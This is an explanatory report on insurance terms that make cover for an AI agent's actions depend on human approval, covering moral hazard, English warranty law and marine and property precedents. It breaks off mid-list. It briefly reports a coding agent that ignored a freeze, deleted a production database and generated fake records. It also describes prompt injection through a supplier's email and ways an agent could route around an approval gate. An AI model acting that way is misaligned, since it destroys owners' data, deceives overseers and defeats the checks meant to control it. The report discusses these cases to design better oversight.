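# Insurance Conditions That Require Human Approval of AI Agent Actions

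## How insurance conditions work and how an AI agent defers to a person

Commercial insurance policies often make payment depend on what the policyholder does. For example, a shop's theft policy may require a working burglar alarm, and the insurer may refuse a burglary claim if the alarm was off. An insurer could do the same with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through software tools with limited human involvement. Their actions can include making payments, deleting data and sending messages. An approval condition is a policy term that makes cover for some of these actions depend on a person's prior approval.

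A retailer might buy insurance against losses caused by an AI agent that can issue refunds, delete customer records and email suppliers. The insurer would probably want a person to approve large refunds, because the money leaves at once and a fraudster will not return it. Deletions are less clear, because one that a backup can reverse costs little, while one that also destroys the backup may cost a great deal. Most supplier emails are harmless, but an email can also place an order or disclose confidential prices. Requiring approval for every email would remove most of the reason for having the agent, so a workable condition has to select actions by their size and by how hard they are to undo.

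### Why insurers set conditions

When an insurer bears part of a firm's losses, the firm still pays the full cost of a precaution but keeps only part of the benefit, so it tends to take too few precautions. This problem is called moral hazard. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) surveys how contracts can respond to it.

Insurers usually respond by leaving some of the loss with the policyholder, often through a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. As a hypothetical example, suppose the retailer could pay staff $6,000 a year to check large refunds, which would cut the yearly chance of a $50,000 loss from 30% to 10%. The checks would save an uninsured retailer $10,000 a year on average, so it would pay for them. If the premium stayed the same either way, a fully insured retailer would save nothing, and one with a $5,000 deductible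 would save only $1,000. The deductible would have to exceed $30,000 before the checks saved the retailer more than they cost, and few firms would want a policy that left them with most of a $50,000 loss.

An insurer can avoid that trade-off by writing the precaution into the contract, at least where someone can verify it. A policy can specify the number of fire extinguishers or the frequency of inspections, as Parra and Winter point out, but a car policy does not specify how closely the driver must watch the road. In their basic model, the insurer's payment is a function *I*(*x*) of the loss *x* alone, because the insurer, or at least a court, cannot observe how much care the policyholder took. An approval condition in effect adds a second variable, a record of whether a person approved the action. The record can show that a manager clicked "approve" at 14:02, but a requirement that the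 manager read the request first would be much harder to enforce, like a requirement that a driver pay attention.

Moral hazard can also lead an insured firm to use its agent in higher-stakes settings. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for agents, lists this among the ways such contracts can fail. Our retailer might buy its policy when the agent can refund at most $200, then a month later raise the limit to $20,000. English law generally allows a policyholder to change the risk in this way without the insurer's consent, so insurers use what Soyer, in *Risk Control Clauses in Insurance Law*, calls risk control clauses. Their main purpose is to keep the risk at the level the two sides agreed when cover began.

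Adverse selection is a different problem, which arises before anyone signs. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines it as the tendency of people with a higher than average probability of loss to seek more insurance than people with less risk. Suppose careful retailers lose an average of $2,000 a year to their AI agents and careless ones lose $10,000. If an insurer cannot tell them apart and attracts equal numbers of each, it must charge about $6,000 just to cover claims. Some careful retailers will find this too expensive and leave, pushing the price towards $10,000 for those who remain.

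Insurers can easily confuse good risks with bad ones when they cover AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes two voice agents that both handle financial advice for customers and look alike from outside, although only one has robust output filtering and proper human oversight. An approval condition helps the insurer somewhat, because a retailer that does not intend to check its refunds has less reason to buy a policy that will not pay for unchecked ones.

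Whether insurers make their customers safer is disputed. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article for the Cato Institute condensed from their 2012 paper *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurance can reduce moral hazard as well as create it. Once the policyholder has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it would have paid out on covered losses that a precaution prevents. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it and still charge less than its rivals. Sceptics point to insurers that underpriced risk to win market share or encouraged box-ticking. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only where insurers' loss prevention outweighs the carelessness that the cover encourages. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in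 the answer, but the framework does not assume that loss prevention is the larger effect. It leaves open whether any particular condition, including an approval condition, does enough to be worth requiring.

### What each kind of term does to a $50,000 loss

An insurer that wants a person to approve large refunds can write this into the policy in several ways, with quite different legal consequences. Suppose the retailer's agent refunds $50,000 to a fraudster's account without anyone's approval. The policy covers such losses with a $5,000 deductible, so if it had no approval term, the insurer would pay $45,000.

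A *warranty* is a promise by the policyholder that something will or will not be done, or that a state of affairs holds. Here the retailer would promise that a person will approve every refund above $10,000. It has broken that promise, so the insurer pays nothing for this loss. The breach also affects the rest of the cover. In English law a breach used to end the cover, but according to the *Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* it now only suspends the cover until the policyholder remedies the breach.

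A *condition precedent* is a requirement that must be met before the insurer is liable. Taylor, Kelmanson and Saunders (2022), in *DLA Piper's Practical Guide for Claims Managers in 2022*, distinguish two versions. One applies to the whole policy, so cover might not start until the retailer has installed approval software. The more common version applies to each claim, so the insurer owes nothing for a refund above $10,000 unless a person approved it. If the retailer breaches this second version, it loses its $50,000 claim, but Merkin and Gürses (2016), in *Insurance contracts after the Insurance Act 2015*, stress that future cover survives.

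English lawyers also use the term *mere condition* for an obligation that has neither of those statuses. The retailer would still have to obtain approval. If it didn't, the insurer could reduce the payment only by any loss it can show the breach caused.

An *exclusion* removes a described kind of loss from cover, and insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI to their ordinary policies. A narrower exclusion could remove only refunds above $10,000 that no person approved. The retailer would then have no insurance for such refunds, but making one would not break a promise to the insurer. Exclusions matter most when a loss has two causes. Under the English rule that Merkin and Gürses set out, the insurer pays nothing if an insured cause and an excluded cause together produce a loss, but it pays if the second cause is one that the policy does not mention. Suppose the policy covers deception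 by outsiders, and a forged email and a missing approval together produced the $50,000 refund. The retailer would recover if the policy did not mention approvals, but would get nothing if it excluded unapproved refunds.

Finally, the term may change only how much the retailer pays. The deductible might rise to $20,000 for unapproved refunds, or the premium might be lower if the retailer has an approval process.

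| Term | What the policy provides | Insurer pays on the $50,000 | Later claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval term | Nothing about approval | $45,000 | Unaffected |
| Warranty | The retailer promises that a person will approve every refund above $10,000 | $0 | At risk until the retailer remedies the breach |
| Condition precedent to liability | The insurer is not liable for a refund above $10,000 unless a person approved it | $0 | Unaffected |
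| Mere condition | The retailer must obtain approval, with no stated consequence | $45,000, less any loss the insurer proves the breach caused | Unaffected |
| Exclusion | The policy does not cover unapproved refunds above $10,000 | $0 | Unaffected |
| Higher deductible | The deductible is $20,000 for unapproved refunds | $30,000 | Unaffected |
| Premium discount | The premium is lower if the retailer has an approval process | $45,000 | Covered, perhaps at a higher price on renewal |

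The entries assume that the wording is clear and that no statute limits its effect. Several jurisdictions have causal-connection rules, of varying strictness, that stop an insurer from relying on a breach unconnected with the loss.

The warranty, the condition precedent and the exclusion all produce a payment of zero on the first claim, but they can produce different payments on a second. If a week later the agent deletes records that cost $20,000 to restore, while refunds are still going out unchecked, the insurer pays $15,000 for the deletion under the condition precedent or the exclusion. Under the warranty it may try to pay nothing, and the retailer would need a causal-connection rule to get the claim paid.

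A clause's label does not settle which of these it is. English courts read the policy as a whole, according to Taylor and colleagues, and may treat a clause as a condition precedent even if it does not use that term. American usage differs. The New York State Senate's *Warranty defined; effect of breach*, part of the state's insurance statute, defines a warranty as a kind of condition precedent, which merges two categories that English law keeps apart. The NAIC glossary uses "conditions" for any requirement that the insured must meet to be paid. A drafter who wants a particular result would do better to spell out what happens to the claim than to rely on the label.

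### From the clause to the agent

Whatever form it takes, the clause binds the policyholder. The agent is not a party to the contract. If the policy requires approval for refunds above $10,000, the retailer must set up the agent so that a person approves them, and otherwise loses the cover. The retailer can do this in three main ways, which give very different degrees of assurance.

The cheapest way to make an agent defer to a person is a written instruction. The retailer adds a sentence to the text the model receives before each task, telling it to ask the finance manager before refunding more than $10,000. Models usually follow such instructions, but nothing forces them to. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that was told to freeze all changes but deleted a production database, then generated about 4,000 fake records. An outsider can also try to override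 the instruction with a prompt injection attack, which hides other instructions in material the agent will read, such as a supplier's email. The model may follow those instead of the retailer's.

The retailer can also let the model decide when to ask a person. Leaving a decision to a person in this way is called deferral, and sending it to a particular person or role is called escalation. A model might defer on a $90 refund because the same customer has had forty refunds that week, a pattern that a $10,000 threshold would miss. This flexibility helps prevent losses but is awkward for an insurance contract. The model may fail to ask in exactly the cases where it has misinterpreted the situation. After a loss, the insurer and the retailer would also have no fixed rule for deciding whether the agent should have deferred.

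An approval gate is software outside the model that holds an action until a person approves or refuses it, so the model does not decide whether to ask for approval. To issue a refund, the model produces a structured request that lists the tool, the customer and the amount. The gate compares the amount with the threshold, lets a $40 refund through and holds one for $12,000 while it notifies the finance manager. If the manager approves, the gate passes the request to the payment system. If the manager refuses or does not reply in time, the gate applies a safe default, a less consequential action such as saving the refund as a draft. The gate can log each step with a time and a name.

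The model cannot skip the gate as long as every route to the payment system runs through it, which depends on the retailer's whole set-up. If the agent also controls a web browser in which someone has logged in to the payment provider, it could issue the same refund there without going through the gate. The retailer's staff may also be able to raise the threshold or switch the gate off on a busy day. And a gate applies only the rules someone has set, so six refunds of $9,000 would pass a rule that checks each refund separately. A firm might therefore sensibly use a gate for the actions that the policy names and leave the model free to defer to a person on others.

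### Enforceable, monitorable, effective

An approval condition has to pass three tests to be of much use to an insurer.

An insurance condition is *enforceable* if the law allows the insurer to refuse or reduce payment when the policyholder breaches it. This depends largely on the kind of term, any causal-connection rule, and how clearly the condition is drafted. For example, the parties could argue about what counts as "appropriate human oversight," but they would have less to argue about if the condition required a finance manager to approve each refund above $10,000 before the agent issues it.

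A condition is *monitorable* if the insurer can find out whether the policyholder complied, at reasonable cost and from evidence it can trust. The insurer need not watch every policyholder all the time. Ben-Shahar and Logue note in their Cato Institute article that insurers often accept an applicant's answers as true and look closely only at the few who later make a claim, which is much cheaper than checking everyone. Trout and colleagues observe that the traces recording an agent's steps can show whether human checkpoints are being triggered as designed, so continuous checking of agents may become cheap as well. An instruction to the model leaves weaker evidence than a gate does, because its text does not show that anyone was asked.

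A condition is *effective* if policyholders who comply have fewer or smaller losses than they would have had without it. A condition can pass the other two tests and fail this one. For example, a manager who approves two hundred refunds an hour without reading them satisfies the clause and leaves a full log, but fraudulent refunds still go through. Effectiveness is also the hardest of the three to measure. Firms that accept and follow an approval condition may also be more careful in other ways, so a lower rate of claims among them does not by itself show that the approvals prevented losses.

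## Marine cover, broken warranties and surveyors who must approve an operation

English judges developed much of the law on insurance conditions in shipping disputes. For more than two centuries, a policyholder who broke a warranty lost all cover from that moment, even if the breach did no harm. Parliament softened the rule in 2015, but policyholders can still lose cover this way under American maritime law. Marine insurers sometimes require an outside expert to approve a tow or a heavy lift before it starts, which closely resembles requiring human approval of an AI agent's actions.

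### The strict rule

In *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), a policyholder had warranted that a ship would sail from Liverpool with 50 hands aboard. The number mattered because a larger crew could better fight off pirates. The ship left Liverpool with 46 men and picked up six more in Anglesey. It had more than the promised 50 aboard when it was later lost. The Court of Appeal recounted in *Lonham Group Limited v Scotbeef Limited & Anor* (2025) that the original judges held the insurer's liability had ended when the ship left Liverpool. The insurer therefore owed nothing for any later loss, whatever the cause.

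The Marine Insurance Act 1906 put this into statute. Under section 33, a policyholder had to comply exactly with a warranty whether or not it mattered to the risk, and a breach discharged the insurer from all liability from that date. Remedying the breach afterwards did not restore cover. Judges developed the same rule for other kinds of insurance, so it would have applied to the retailer with the refund agent. If the retailer had warranted that a person would approve every refund above $10,000, one unapproved refund of $10,001 in January would have left it without cover for a theft in December.

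The rule made warranties very easy to enforce. It also gave insurers little reason to ask whether a particular warranty prevented losses, since they could rely on any breach. The Court of Appeal attributes the rule's severity to the period in which it developed, when policyholders knew a great deal about the risk and insurers knew very little. This was much less true of shipping by the late twentieth century. An insurer of AI agents may be closer to the eighteenth-century position, because the retailer can see how its agent works and which routes bypass the approval gate, while the insurer mostly can't.

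### What the Insurance Act 2015 changed

Part 3 of the UK's Insurance Act 2015 still requires exact compliance with warranties but changes what happens after a breach.

Section 10 abolishes the rule that a breach discharges the insurer. Instead, the insurer owes nothing for a loss that occurs after the breach and before the policyholder remedies it, or for a later loss attributable to something that happened in that period. Normally the policyholder remedies a breach by ceasing to be in breach. If the warranty set a deadline that has passed, it is enough that the risk later becomes essentially the one the parties originally had in mind. The ship in *De Hahn* left Liverpool with fewer than the required 50 men, but under this rule cover would probably have resumed after Anglesey, when it had 52 aboard.

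The suspension does not apply if the insurer waives the breach, if a later law makes compliance illegal, or if circumstances change so that the warranty no longer applies. The exception for changed circumstances might help a retailer that had stopped letting its agent issue refunds.

Section 11 deals with breaches that have no bearing on the loss. It applies to a term, such as a warranty, condition precedent or exclusion, if compliance would tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot rely on the breach if the policyholder shows that it could not have increased the risk of the actual loss in the circumstances in which it occurred. The explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* give the example of a policyholder who fails to fit the required window lock before a flood damages the building. The lock would not have kept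 the water out, so the insurer should pay for the flood damage.

That example is easy, but closer cases are difficult for the policyholder, who must show that the breach *could not* have increased the risk. Showing that the breach did not in fact cause the loss is not enough, because the notes make clear that this is not the test under section 11. This makes it harder for a policyholder to rely on the argument that a manager would have approved a fraudulent refund anyway.

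One example can illustrate both sections. Suppose the retailer warrants that a person will approve every refund above $10,000 before the agent issues it. On Monday an employee switches the approval gate off, and an hour later the agent issues a $12,000 refund that nobody has reviewed. On Friday someone switches the gate back on, which probably remedies the breach. Without the warranty, the policy would cover all the losses in the table.

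| Loss | Strict rule | Insurance Act 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| On Wednesday the agent refunds $50,000 to a fraudster without approval | Insurer pays nothing | Insurer pays nothing, because the missing approval could have increased the risk |
| On Wednesday a former employee steals customer records with an old password | Insurer pays nothing | Insurer pays, because missing refund approvals could not have increased the risk of this theft |
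| On Thursday the agent orders an unapproved $50,000 refund, and the bank pays the fraudster the next Tuesday | Insurer pays nothing | Insurer pays nothing, because the loss is attributable to Thursday's order |
| The next Wednesday the agent deletes customer records by mistake | Insurer pays nothing | Insurer pays, because cover has resumed |

Section 11 does not, however, protect a policyholder who breaks a term "defining the risk as a whole." The explanatory notes give the example of a requirement not to use a property or vehicle commercially. Using a vehicle for deliveries all day carries a different risk from family use, so the insurer can refuse a claim even if the accident had nothing to do with the deliveries.

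The scope of this exception is unclear. The Singapore High Court discussed the phrase in 2025, in a case about a policy under English law, but its comments were not needed for the decision and do not bind English courts, as CPB Law points out in *The High Court of Singapore has weighed in on the interpretation*. On appeal, the Singapore Court of Appeal expressly declined to say whether the High Court's reading was correct (*Argoglobal Underwriting Asia Pacific Pte Ltd and others v Oversea-Chinese Banking Corp*, 2026).

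This uncertainty matters because insurers can write approval conditions broadly or narrowly. If a retailer promises to run its agent "only under human supervision," the insurer could argue that the promise describes the whole business it agreed to insure. If that argument succeeded, the retailer could not use section 11 to recover for the stolen customer records. The argument would be much weaker for a promise about refunds above $10,000, which is meant to prevent one kind of loss.

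An insurer and a business can also agree on harsher consequences than the Act provides. Under sections 16 and 17, the insurer must take sufficient steps to draw the harsher term to the policyholder's attention before they make the contract, and the term must be clear and unambiguous about its effect. How much the insurer must do depends partly on the kind of policyholder, so it would presumably have to do more for a corner shop than for a multinational with a specialist broker. A policyholder that actually knew about the term cannot complain that the insurer failed to point it out. An insurer could still try to make one unapproved refund end all cover, but it would have to state that effect clearly and point out the term to the retailer, who might then choose another insurer.

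### Lonham v Scotbeef

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Scotbeef*, in March 2025, was the first at appeal level on how the Act treats warranties. Scotbeef, a meat producer, kept frozen meat in a refrigerated warehouse run by D&S Storage. Lonham insured D&S against claims from its customers. In October 2019 Scotbeef received six pallets of mouldy meat from the warehouse, and an inspection the following April found another 102,355 kg unfit for people or animals to eat. Scotbeef claimed £395,588. D&S went into liquidation, so Scotbeef pursued Lonham directly, under a 2010 Act that lets a claimant claim on an insolvent company's liability insurance.

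D&S had told Lonham that it traded on the standard terms of the Food Storage and Distribution Federation, a trade association. Those terms limited D&S's liability to £250 a tonne and barred claims after nine months. Lonham based its premium, only £1,975 for the year, on what D&S said about its terms. With the limit in place, the 102 tonnes of spoiled meat would have cost D&S, and so Lonham, about £25,600. But D&S had never made the terms part of its contract with Scotbeef. It mentioned them on its weekly invoices until February 2019, and after that on only one invoice, vaguely.

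The policy made several things conditions precedent to Lonham's liability. The dispute concerned three of them:

1. D&S must make a full declaration of its current trading terms when the policy began.
2. D&S must trade continuously on the declared and approved terms during the policy.
3. D&S must take all reasonable and practicable steps to include those terms in all its contracts.

The trial judge read the three parts together and treated them as *representations*, statements that a policyholder makes to the insurer before the contract is made. If a representation is honest but wrong, the insurer's remedy depends on what it would have done had it known the truth. Lonham had not proved that it would have refused to insure D&S on any terms, so it lost.

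The Court of Appeal held that the judge should have read each part separately. The declaration in part 1 concerned the facts when cover began, so it was a representation. Section 9 of the Act prevents an insurer from converting a representation into a warranty, and the parties cannot contract out of that protection. Parts 2 and 3 concerned what D&S would do during the policy, so the court called them future warranties. They were also conditions precedent, because the policy described them that way and elsewhere allowed the insurer to refuse the whole claim for a breach.

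Once the court had classified parts 2 and 3 as warranties, section 10 settled the case. D&S was in breach before the loss and had not remedied the breach by the time the meat spoiled, so Lonham owed nothing. The court held without much discussion that section 11 did not help Scotbeef. Scotbeef also argued that Lonham had not made the clause's harsh effect clear enough to meet section 17's requirements for contracting out. The court rejected this because Lonham was relying on the effect of section 10 itself and had not contracted out of anything.

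An insurer should choose the tense of an approval condition carefully. If the retailer writes on its application form that "a manager approves all refunds above $10,000," this is a representation, and the insurer's remedy for an honest mistake may be limited. If the retailer promises that a manager *will* approve them throughout the policy, this is a warranty, and the insurer owes nothing for a fraudulent refund that no manager approved. Insurers that only ask about human oversight on a questionnaire may therefore have weaker rights than they expect.

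D&S had believed that the trade terms were part of its contract with Scotbeef, but the claim still failed. A retailer's managers could easily make a similar mistake, believing that every large refund goes through the approval gate when a software update has opened another route to the payment system. The lapse could go unnoticed for months, as D&S's did after the wording disappeared from its invoices.

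Under Part 3, Lonham would still have covered a claim if D&S had taken all reasonable and practicable steps to include its terms in the contract but failed. The policy listed some of these steps, such as mentioning the terms in quotations and on all invoices. An approval condition could work the same way. The retailer would keep its cover if it had installed and tested a gate that then failed because of a fault in someone else's software. The insurer would bear more risk, but the retailer would lose its cover only for things it could control.

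### A missing certificate

*MOK Petro Energy FZC v Argo (No 604) Limited & Ors* (High Court of Justice, 2024) concerned a policyholder that had most of the required checks done but lacked one of the documents. MOK, an oil trader in Dubai, insured a cargo of petrol blended with methanol for $7.5 million on a voyage from Oman to Yemen. About nine tonnes of water got into the cargo during loading. Methanol absorbs water, and a blend with too much water separates into two layers when it cools. The Yemeni authorities saw this separation in their samples and refused the cargo.

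The policy contained a warranty that a recognised marine surveyor would carry out a survey, including "inspection/certification" of the cleanliness of the ship's tanks and of the pipelines between ship and shore. The surveyor inspected and certified the tanks. An inspector checked the pipelines by opening the drain valves at the lowest point to look for leftover liquid, then tapping the pipes and listening for a hollow sound. The judge, Mrs Justice Dias, accepted that this inspection was adequate. But nobody certified the pipelines until March 2023, almost six years later, after the lawsuit had begun.

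She held that inspection and certification were separate requirements and that MOK had to meet both. The policy set no deadline for the certificate, so MOK had a reasonable time to provide it. Six years was far too long, and MOK had therefore broken the warranty.

MOK then relied on section 11, arguing that the only breach was a missing certificate, which could not have let water into a pipe. The judge disagreed. In her view, section 11 requires a court to look at the whole term, not at the particular way in which the policyholder broke it. Complying with the whole warranty, including a proper inspection, could reduce the risk of water contamination, so failing to comply could have increased that risk. The insurers could therefore rely on the breach.

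This reading is open to question. Section 11 refers to non-compliance "with the term," which supports the judge, but it also refers to the loss in the circumstances in which it occurred, and in those circumstances an inspector had checked the pipes. The judge thought the paragraph of the explanatory notes about direct causal links confirmed her reading, but that paragraph does not discuss a term that a policyholder has kept in part. Her comments were also not necessary to the result, because MOK had already lost by failing to prove that the cargo was sound to begin with. HSF Kramer, a law firm, describes the judgment as the first to consider section 11 at all. HFW, which acted for MOK and so is not neutral, writes in *Court gives pause for thought on issues of damage* that the judgment leaves open some questions of concern for policyholders.

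If other courts follow *MOK Petro*, the outcome of a claim could depend on how an approval condition is divided into terms. Suppose one term requires a manager to approve each large refund and the retailer to keep a log of the approval. A manager carefully checks and approves a $30,000 refund, but a fraud deceives both the manager and the agent, and a disk failure destroys the log. The insurer could argue that the term as a whole reduces the risk of fraud and refuse to pay, even though the lost log made no difference. If approval and record-keeping were separate terms, the retailer could answer that the missing log could not have increased the risk of this fraud. It would still need another way to prove that the manager had approved the refund.

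A record-keeping term should also have a deadline. The judge in *MOK Petro* noted that it was unclear whether the loss had come before or after the breach, because nobody had given evidence of what a reasonable time for the certificate would have been. The insurers would have been liable for a loss that came before the breach. A policy can avoid that problem by requiring the software to log each approval before it releases the refund.

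The policy also stated that failure to comply with a warranty would "in normal circumstances" void the insurance. MOK, rather than the insurers, argued that this wording contracted out of the 2015 Act, because it hoped to show that the insurers had since behaved as if the policy were still valid. The judge held that the words were only a warning with no contractual effect, and that they were too vague to contract out anyway. An insurer that wants a harsher result needs much more definite wording.

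### The grounded yacht

American maritime law has no equivalent of the 2015 Act. *Great Lakes v. Raiders Retreat*, which reached the US Supreme Court, concerned a 70-foot motor yacht that ran aground near Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in June 2019. Its owner, the Pennsylvania company Raiders Retreat Realty, had insured it against damage for $550,000 with Great Lakes. Great Lakes investigated and found that the inspection tags on two fire extinguishers and on the built-in fire suppression system had expired in May 2015. There had been no fire, but Great Lakes still refused the claim because the owner had warranted that it would keep the equipment in good order, including certification and tagging.

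The contract selected established federal maritime law and, where there was none, the law of New York. The owner wanted Pennsylvania law, under which it could bring additional claims against the insurer for bad faith and unfair trade practices. A federal appeals court held that Pennsylvania's public policy might override the contract's choice of law. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Great Lakes Ins. SE v. Raiders Retreat Realty Co* (2024), holding that choice-of-law clauses in maritime contracts are presumptively enforceable under federal maritime law, subject to narrow exceptions. As Coyle (2024) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Great Lakes*, the Court decided that a conflict with a state's strong public policy does not make such a clause unenforceable.

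The Supreme Court did not decide whether the owner had broken the warranty, or whether an insurer may refuse a claim over a breach unconnected with the loss. It also did not revisit its 1955 decision in *Wilburn Boat*, which found no established federal rule on breach of warranty in marine insurance and so left the matter to state law. Great Lakes argued that *Wilburn Boat* was inconsistent with the Court's modern preference for uniform maritime rules, but the Court saw no need to resolve the point.

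In July 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, in *Great Lakes Insurance SE v. Raiders Retreat Realty Co., LLC* (2024), applied the contract's choice of law and held that the expired tags broke the warranty. The owner had argued that the extinguishers worked, but under the policy a breach of any warranty voided the insurance from the beginning. The court gave judgment for the insurer.

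Under the 2015 Act the owner would have had a good answer, since an out-of-date tag on a fire extinguisher could not have increased the risk of running aground. The insurer would have had to argue that its wording contracted out of section 11. That wording was much clearer than the warning in *MOK Petro*, but the insurer would also have had to show that it drew the term to the owner's attention, unless the owner already knew of it. American states differ on whether a breach must have some bearing on the loss, so a retailer with an AI agent should read the choice-of-law clause as carefully as the one on approvals.

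### Surveyors who must approve an operation

The yacht policy also required more than the owner's word that recommended work had been done. If the insurer requested a survey, the owner warranted that skilled workmen would carry out all its recommendations before any loss, and that the surveyor or the repair yard would certify this in writing. A survey in 2016 recommended servicing and tagging the fire suppression system. The owner of the company then signed a letter to Great Lakes certifying that he had complied with all the recommendations, and wrote "N/A" in the column for outstanding work. Great Lakes renewed the policy. Three years later the tag still showed that the last certification had expired in 2015, so the letter, true or not, had given Great Lakes very little assurance. Great Lakes alleged that the letter was a misrepresentation, which the owner denied, and the court decided the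 case on the warranty.

For riskier operations, such as a long tow or a heavy offshore lift, a marine insurer can require approval from a *marine warranty surveyor*, an independent expert who examines the operation. If the policy makes this approval a warranty, the operation must not start until the surveyor has given it, usually by issuing a certificate. The surveyor may also recommend repairs or set limits on how the operation proceeds.

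The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Marina Offshore Pte Ltd v China Insurance Co (Singapore) Pte Ltd* (2006) shows how requiring a surveyor's approval can work and where the wording can fail. In 2003 Marina Offshore bought the *Marina Iris*, a 21-year-old Japanese tugboat that had been out of use for about ten months, and wanted to sail it from Kobe to Singapore. Two insurers were reluctant because of the boat's age but agreed to cover it for $800,000. The policies contained a warranty that a named firm would carry out a satisfactory survey of the tug's seaworthiness and condition for the voyage. They also required compliance with all recommendations, at the owner's expense, before the tug left Kobe.

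The owner's broker persuaded the insurers to appoint Captain Tony Goh as surveyor. Goh had inspected the tug for the owner two months earlier, when the owner was thinking of buying it. He attended the tug several times from 19 December, in the dockyard and during a sea trial outside the port. His certificate of 25 December was for a single voyage from Kobe to Singapore in fair weather. It contained six recommendations, on matters such as fuel, ballast, daily reports and keeping a lookout. One was to follow the nearest coast, weather permitting, and to seek shelter if the weather turned bad.

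The *Marina Iris* left Kobe on the afternoon of 26 December and sank during the night. All six crew members died.

The insurers argued, among other defences, that the tug had not followed the recommended route. The trial judge agreed and held that the route was part of the warranty, so the owner had no cover. The Court of Appeal disagreed on this point. The owner had promised to comply with recommendations *before* the tug left Kobe, and nobody can follow a route before setting out. The survey was also of the vessel's seaworthiness and condition, not its route. One of the insurers had expressly called for a survey of the route in earlier policies and could have done so again. Because breaking a warranty had severe consequences, the court required the insurer to state the owner's obligation clearly. It refused to imply a warranty merely because following the advice would have been sensible.

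An approval for an AI agent can come with conditions of the same kind. A manager might approve a $40,000 order on condition that the agent first confirms the delivery address, or stops if the price rises by more than 5%. If the insurance policy requires only that a person approve the order before the agent places it, the retailer has probably complied even if the agent ignores such conditions. An insurer that wants cover to depend on them must also require the retailer to observe them while the agent carries out the task. The approval gate would then need to compare the final order with what the manager approved, as well as hold the first request.

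The choice of surveyor caused a dispute in the Argoglobal case, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in March 2026. The owners of a new offshore rig, the *Teras Lyza*, wanted to tow it from Vietnam to Taiwan. They first approached the surveying firm Braemar, which the insurers approved in advance, but ended up using another firm, Techwise. In late May 2018 Techwise issued a certificate that the rig was fit for towing, a certificate approving the voyage, a report on the rig's suitability and a report on its departure. The tow left on 30 May, and the rig capsized on 5 June.

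The insurers alleged that the owners dropped Braemar because it would have refused approval or set conditions that the owners did not want to meet. The courts did not accept this. The trial judge found that Braemar had only raised comments for clarification. A captain working for the owners testified that they could deal with Techwise's comments without bringing in other companies. The appeal judges noted that nobody had called the Braemar contact or the insurance broker as a witness, so it remained unclear why the talks with Braemar had ended and what the owners had told the insurers.

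Even if nothing improper happened, the case shows why an insurer might want control over who gives approval. A policyholder that can choose its approver can look for a more lenient one. Inside a company, this is easy. If the finance manager keeps refusing an agent's requests, someone can change a setting to send them to a colleague who accepts them. A condition could reduce this risk by naming the roles that may approve requests and requiring the insurer's consent before the retailer changes those roles.

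The owners' certificates did not secure payment for the rig. The bank that had financed the rig, which was insured for $56 million, claimed under the policy and won at trial. The Court of Appeal reversed this because the bank had not proved that an insured peril caused the capsize, or that recovery and repair would have cost more than the insured value. An approval condition does not remove this burden of proof. A retailer with a perfect approval log would still have to show that the policy covers its kind of loss, and how much it lost.

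Neither case shows whether surveyors make marine operations safer. Courts hear about a survey when a vessel is lost and the parties disagree about who should pay, so they do not hear about tows that a surveyor stopped or repairs that prevented a sinking. Testing whether surveys work would require comparing losses on similar operations with and without one, but insurers may require surveys for the operations that were already the most dangerous.

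A surveyor is still likely to be a better check than an employee who clicks "approve" on a prompt. The surveyor works for a separate firm and need not share the owner's wish to leave on schedule, although *Marina Offshore* shows that the separation can be imperfect. The employee may have customers waiting and a boss who wants them served. A surveyor also has specialist knowledge and examines the vessel itself, while a prompt may show the employee only the agent's summary of its proposed action. If that summary omits a suspicious change of bank details, the employee is unlikely to notice it.

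A surveyor's approval can also have a definite scope. Goh's certificate was for one tug on one voyage in fair weather, so a reader could tell it did not cover a trip through a storm. Some approval prompts have an option to allow an action every time in future, and an employee who chooses it may not realise how many different situations it covers.

A gate's log can prove who approved a refund and when, often more reliably than paper. A survey report can also describe what the surveyor examined, what was wrong and what the owner had to do about it, which helps the insurer judge whether to rely on the approval. The timing of the record also matters. Goh released his full report on 31 December, after the tug had sunk, and the parties argued at trial about its contents and effect. An approval log would be more useful to an insurer if, before the agent acted, it stored the evidence the manager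 saw and any conditions on the approval.

An owner can wait several days for a surveyor before a voyage that puts a $56 million rig at risk, but a retailer cannot wait that long for each of the fifty large refunds it might issue in a week. It could instead have an outside expert review the parts of the system that change less often. Before cover begins, the expert could check that every route to the payment system runs through the approval gate, test whether an agent can get around it, and certify the result for a stated version of the software. The retailer would need a new certificate after any major change, and its own staff would still approve individual refunds.

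## Property cover, hot-work permits and sprinkler conditions

Property insurers rely on hot-work permits, which someone on the site signs before each job, such as welding a pipe. A permit is quicker to get than a marine survey, which can take days, so it suits factory work that cannot wait that long. Insurers also require devices such as sprinklers, which must work all the time but need nobody's approval. An approval condition for an AI agent would resemble both, since the approval gate has to stay on and a person has to approve each large refund.

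### How a hot-work permit works

Hot work means welding, cutting, grinding, torch roofing and other jobs that produce flames, sparks or enough heat to start a fire. A fire may not start straight away. *Fire protection during hot work* (Varan, Hagen and Kalheim, 2024) describes how heat can travel along a metal pipe and ignite material hidden inside a building's structure, where the fire grows slowly and is hard to spot.

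The US property insurer FM revised its permit form in August 2024, and a North Carolina college posts it online as Durham Tech's *Hot Work Permit*. If's *Hot work permit* (2025), from a Nordic insurer, is similar but has more detail on who may sign. A job under these forms goes roughly as follows:

1. The people planning the job look for a way to avoid hot work. UCF's *Hot Work* (2025), a university safety fact sheet, suggests clamped pipe or hydraulic shears as alternatives.
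2. Management appoints the people who may authorise hot work. If expects them to have training in the risks and enough standing to make others comply. They may not issue a permit for work they will do themselves.
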